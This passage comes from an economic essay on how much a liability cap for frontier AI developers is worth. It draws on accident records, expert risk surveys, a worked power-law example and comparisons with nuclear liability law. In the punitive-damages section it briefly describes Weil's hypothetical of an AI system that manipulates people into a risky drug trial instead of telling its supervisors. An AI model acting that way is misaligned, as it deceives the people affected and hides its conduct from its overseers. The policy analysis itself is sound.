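The method is useful for valuing a cap because it measures the harm that the AI model adds to what attackers could already do, which is close to what a victim must prove about causation in court. But expected damage is an average, and the value of a cap depends on the size of single incidents. A thousand separate attacks that each do $10 million of damage add up to $10 billion, but none of them comes near a $10 billion cap. An analyst would need the distribution of damage per incident and the share of that damage that courts would assign to one developer.

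Models of attacks also leave out accidents in which no human intends harm. Reactor engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no comparable record of how often AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

Insurers and economists sometimes estimate the cost of a detailed catastrophe scenario without giving it a probability. These totals can badly overstate liability. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and damaged property account for only $56 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour. If an AI catastrophe followed the same pattern, a developer would probably owe nothing for most of the lost output, since ordinary liability law seldom covers purely financial losses.

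### The accident record

No AI accident has been on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, so the record can set only an upper limit on how often one happens. Roughly ten leading developers over the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 make 40 developer-years. If each developer had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, there would be a 67% chance of seeing none in that time. Even if the annual chance were 7%, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing none.

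Those 40 developer-years are also a poor guide to the future because the models and their uses have changed so much. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue extended to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. If the chance of an accident depends on how much people use AI, most of the relevant experience is less than two years old.

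Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are becoming more serious. They contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. They also argue that AI agents are gaining new abilities faster than they are becoming reliable. The analysts who gave less weight to old reactor accidents still had decades of operating data, but an analyst who gave less weight to old AI incidents would have almost no data left.

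### What firms and investors reveal

Developers' support for legal protection shows that they value it, but OpenAI supported the Illinois safe harbour without saying how much money it was worth. Anthropic says in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning doesn't show how likely those risks are, because a company selling shares has good reason to list every danger it can think of. Investors may sue over one it left out.

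Share prices may eventually help to value a cap. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so their price would now reflect investors' reaction to a proposed cap. The worked example below suggests that the reaction could be too small to detect.

### What experts expect

Forecasts are the main evidence that remains, and two surveys from 2026 give very different impressions of the risk.

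The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, run from May 19 to June 10, 2026, on the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and 35% among the public. Assuming that such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and even odds of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

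The experts' two medians together imply about a 15% chance by 2031, or roughly 3% a year. This probability covers the whole world, and much of it may come from events far too small for a cap to matter. At the $5 million per death that Falk used for reactors, 50 deaths come to $250 million. The question also covers military systems and transport accidents, for which a frontier AI developer might owe nothing.

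Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and got much higher numbers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would lead to a catastrophe in the next five years. They answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. A catastrophe was defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments took no new precautions, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. With practical precautions, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

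So the experts in the earlier survey gave one kind of risk a higher chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 than the later panel gave any AI event with 50 deaths by 2031. The questions differ enough to explain some of this gap. The later panel had to imagine an event, while the earlier one could count gradual harm, including inequality and environmental damage. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. Their categories also overlap, so adding the 24 probabilities would count some disasters twice.

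The earlier survey's answers provide little help with losses just above a $10 billion cap, because its scale has a gap there. As the paper describes it, "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion.

### A worked example

Suppose that a law caps a developer's liability at $10 billion per incident, and that the developer's ability to pay is $500 billion. The chance that it causes more than $10 billion of harm for which courts would hold it responsible is 1% a year. Larger harms are rarer, according to the curve

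S(L) = 0.01 × (L/10)^(−k)

where L is in billions of dollars and k sets how quickly the probability falls. Doubling the harm divides the probability by 4 if k = 2, by 2 if k = 1, and by about 1.4 if k = 0.5. The cap is worth the area under this curve between $10 billion and $500 billion:

Value = ∫ 0.01 × (x/10)^(−k) dx, from x = 10 to x = 500

When k = 1, this is 0.1 × ln(50), or 0.391. For any other k it is

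0.1 × (50^(1−k) − 1) / (1 − k)

which gives 0.098 for k = 2 and 1.214 for k = 0.5. In dollars, the cap is worth $98 million, $391 million or $1.2 billion a year, depending on the tail. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption changed | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $98 million | $391 million | $1.21 billion |
| Yearly chance of 0.1% | $9.8 million | $39 million | $121 million |
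| Yearly chance of 5% | $490 million | $1.96 billion | $6.07 billion |
| Ability to pay of $50 billion | $80 million | $161 million | $247 million |
| Ability to pay of $1.3 trillion | $99 million | $487 million | $2.08 billion |
| Cap of $200 billion | $3 million | $92 million | $520 million |
| Loading by the Swiss formula | $703 million | $2.76 billion | $6.48 billion |

A developer's ability to pay hardly affects the value of the cap when k = 2, because very large harms are so rare in that case. When k = 0.5, raising the ability to pay from $50 billion to $1.3 trillion makes the cap more than eight times as valuable.

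OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion in October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*), and Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of that month (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). The values in the first row equal 0.2% to 2.4% of OpenAI's revenue, or 0.1% to 1.5% of Anthropic's. For comparison, the $13.4 million a year derived from the reactor accident record is about 2% of a large reactor's revenue. With the Swiss loading, the AI cap would be worth up to 13% of OpenAI's revenue and 8% of Anthropic's, though no insurer has offered cover on this scale at any price.

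It is hard to say whether $500 billion is a reasonable estimate of a developer's ability to pay. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and a little over $1.3 trillion after its shares fell later that day, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). But that value depends on expected future profits. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, and a catastrophe might end its business. It has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for whatever was left. For such a company, $50 billion may be a more accurate estimate than $500 billion.

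If investors valued the cap at ten times its yearly worth, the $1.21 billion in the first row would add about $12 billion, or less than 1%, to Anthropic's market value. A share price can easily move that much on an ordinary day.

The 1% probability is a round number. The later survey implies a lower figure, and the earlier one a higher figure. The later survey implies 3% a year. If one such event in ten did more than $10 billion of harm and five developers shared the risk equally, each would have a chance of about 0.07% a year, and with k = 1 the cap would be worth roughly $26 million. The earlier survey's 21.5% over five years is about 4.7% a year, or 0.9% for each of five developers, but for harm above $100 billion. With k = 1, harm above $10 billion would be ten times as likely, and the cap would be worth about $3.7 billion. Both values are probably too high, because they assume that courts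 would always hold a developer responsible. They differ by a factor of about 140 even though both use the same assumption about the tail.

The insurers' prices, which suggest a yearly probability of 2% to 10% at $500 million, offer a rough check on the tail. Extended down to that amount, the curve gives 4.5% if k = 0.5, which is within that range, but 20% if k = 1 and four such incidents a year if k = 2. So if 1% is right at $10 billion, either the tail is heavy or the curve bends somewhere below the cap. It is at least as likely that 1% is too high.

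### How AI differs from reactors

Reactors of similar size and design carry roughly similar risks, so a reactor-year is a sensible unit, but AI has no obvious equivalent. An analyst could count developers, models, training runs or hours of use, and each choice would lead to a different forecast of the number of accidents as the industry grows. The example uses developer-years only because a cap would apply to a developer.

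The lack of similar units is also a problem for any industry pool. The owners of 95 reactors can share the bill equally because their risks are roughly equal. But if four AI developers each had a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year and a fifth, more careless one had a 3% chance, equal sharing would charge the careless developer only one-fifth of the bill even though it caused three-fifths of the accidents. Five members are also too few to spread a loss widely. Trout and colleagues add that a disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, so the others might be short of money when their payments fell due.

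The risk also changes each time a developer releases a model. A reactor may run for 40 years on much the same design, but an AI developer may already have replaced the model on which last year's estimate was based. If the 1% chance in the example doubled every year, the value of the cap would rise from $391 million now to $3.1 billion in three years. Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums on tests of the current model instead of past claims. They also propose that governments share summary results from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Testing would reveal changes in risk sooner, but someone would still have to convert test scores into the probability of a lawsuit.

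A liability cap can be valuable simply because copies of an AI model share the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model, each has a 1% chance a year of losing $20 million because of it, and the developer's liability is capped at $10 billion. Expected losses total $200 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, about ten businesses suffer one in a typical year, and the total never comes close to the cap. If instead a single flaw causes all 1,000 losses at once, there is a 1% chance a year of a $20 billion bill. Expected losses are still $200 million a year, but half of that amount is now above the cap, so the cap is worth $100 million a year to the developer.

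That result depends on how the law defines an incident. If each business's loss counted as a separate incident with its own $10 billion limit, the cap would be worth nothing. Insurers already face this problem in their contracts, and Trout and colleagues advise them to specify what makes several losses count as one.

Misuse by other people creates a further gap between the public's risk and the developer's. Suppose the chance of harm above $10 billion is 5% a year, but courts would hold the developer liable in only a fifth of cases because they would treat criminals' actions as the main cause of the rest. The developer's chance of owing that much is then 1% a year, as in the example, so the cap is worth the same as before, even though people outside the company bear five times the risk that its liability reflects.

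On these numbers, a law modelled on nuclear liability might be no better for developers than present law. It would make the developer pay for every catastrophe, including those caused by misuse, but only up to the cap. With k = 1, the developer would save $391 million a year on harm above $10 billion. However, the developer would pay the first $10 billion in 5% of years instead of 1%, which would cost at least $400 million a year more. The net effect on the developer would be roughly neutral, and victims would be more likely to receive some compensation. A cap added to present law without the stricter liability would be worth the full $391 million a year to the developer.

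### Harm that no court could compensate

Some AI disasters could be so large that a damages award would be meaningless. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. With slow progress, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. Courts might not survive such a catastrophe to order payment. Even if they did, at $5 million per death, killing a tenth of the world's population would cause about $4,000 trillion of harm, thousands of times what the most valuable companies could pay.

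Because of this, a cap's value doesn't reflect how dangerous the activity is. In the example, the developer can save at most 1% of $490 billion, or $4.9 billion a year, however bad the worst case, but the public's loss has no such limit. The next table extends the example's curve to a worst case of $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year.

| Tail | Value of the cap to the developer per year | Public's expected harm above the cap per year | Share the developer would bear without the cap |
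|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | $98 million | $100 million | 98% |
| k = 1 | $391 million | $921 million | 42% |
| k = 0.5 | $1.21 billion | $19.8 billion | 6% |

If the tail is as heavy as in the last row, a low value for the cap is very weak evidence that the technology is safe, and abolishing the cap would leave most of the risk where it was. *Catastrophic Liability* makes a similar point about the Price-Anderson Act, that capping liability doesn't limit the risk of harm.

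Weil proposes punitive damages for this situation. In Noema, he describes an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a trial of a risky drug and, instead of telling its supervisors, manipulates people into taking part. The victims' injuries might be modest, but the same behaviour in another setting could be disastrous.

A cap could defeat the proposal if it covered punitive damages. Suppose a court decides that a near miss had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 trillion disaster. Under Weil's rule, the award would be about $100 billion, and a $10 billion cap would cut that by 90%. The developer would also benefit from the cap more often, since near misses should be more common than disasters.

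The award depends on the 1 in 1,000 probability. At 1 in a million, it would be $100 million, well below the cap. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that estimating harm that never happened is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but argues that any programme to reduce AI risk, including a subsidy, at least implicitly requires such an estimate.

### Benefits that developers cannot capture

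The best economic argument for a cap is that a developer that must pay for all the harm its AI causes, but receives only part of the benefit, will release too little. When a model helps a scientist discover a drug, for example, the developer earns a subscription fee and most of the gain goes to patients. Trout relies partly on this argument in proposing a cap.

The argument has some support in legal scholarship. According to *The Domain of Torts*, the rules that courts apply to accidents depend on whether the activity that caused the harm has private or public benefits. If that is right, taking the wider benefits of AI into account would not be new. But this is a theory of how the law works, and it doesn't settle how generous the law should be to a particular industry.

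Heyes writes in Regulation that a liability cap is a deliberate distortion, so its supporters must show that it offsets some other distortion in the market. He accepts that the early nuclear industry had a coherent case as a new technology that needed temporary protection. He doesn't accept that a cap is justified because nobody would invest without it, since that would be equally true of an industry not worth having. AI developers would struggle to argue that they need protection to get started, given how easily they have raised money. The argument that they don't capture all the benefits they create is stronger, because it applies to mature industries too.

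Those uncaptured benefits would justify further help for developers only if they exceeded the expected harm that developers already avoid paying for. In the example, bankruptcy would end the developer's payments at $500 billion even without a cap. With a worst case of $100 trillion, expected harm beyond that point is about $530 million a year if k = 1 and $18.6 billion a year if k = 0.5.

An open payment would be a better way to help developers than a cap, because a cap gives the most to those that impose the most risk. Suppose two developers' models bring the public equal benefits, but one has a 1% yearly chance of causing harm above $10 billion and the other has a 0.1% chance. With k = 1, the cap is worth $391 million to the first and $39 million to the second. The government could instead pay each of them $215 million a year, which would cost the same in total without giving more to the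 riskier developer.

A payment, unlike a cap, also preserves the developer's incentive to reduce risk. The riskier developer might, for example, be able to halve its 1% chance of an incident above $10 billion by spending $100 million a year on safety. Without a cap, this would reduce its expected liability from such incidents by about $246 million a year, so it would spend the money. With the cap, it would save only $50 million a year, so it wouldn't. If the developer were instead paid for the benefits of its models, it would still have reason to spend the $100 million, as long as the payment didn't depend on how much risk it took.

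If Trout is right that liability far above $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful, a cap at that level does little damage to safety, and most of the case for a payment disappears. A $10 billion cap could do more damage, because developers may well have affordable ways to prevent harms costing between $10 billion and $200 billion.

Legislators would have to fund a payment every year and estimate benefits that nobody has measured, whereas a cap appears to cost nothing until a disaster happens. A payment also wouldn't protect a developer from ruin, and that risk may matter more to its lenders and suppliers than the average yearly cost.

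Trout and colleagues favour a compromise in which private insurance pays first, the industry next and the government covers the rest. In return, developers might have to pay premiums, disclose more about their models and meet security requirements. They cite the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent and describe the government as paying the third layer, but that federal guarantee ended for large reactors in 1982. A guarantee for AI would therefore give victims more protection than American nuclear law does now, and the premiums would make developers pay for at least part of it. To match the premiums to the risk, the government would need the probabilities missing from every method above.
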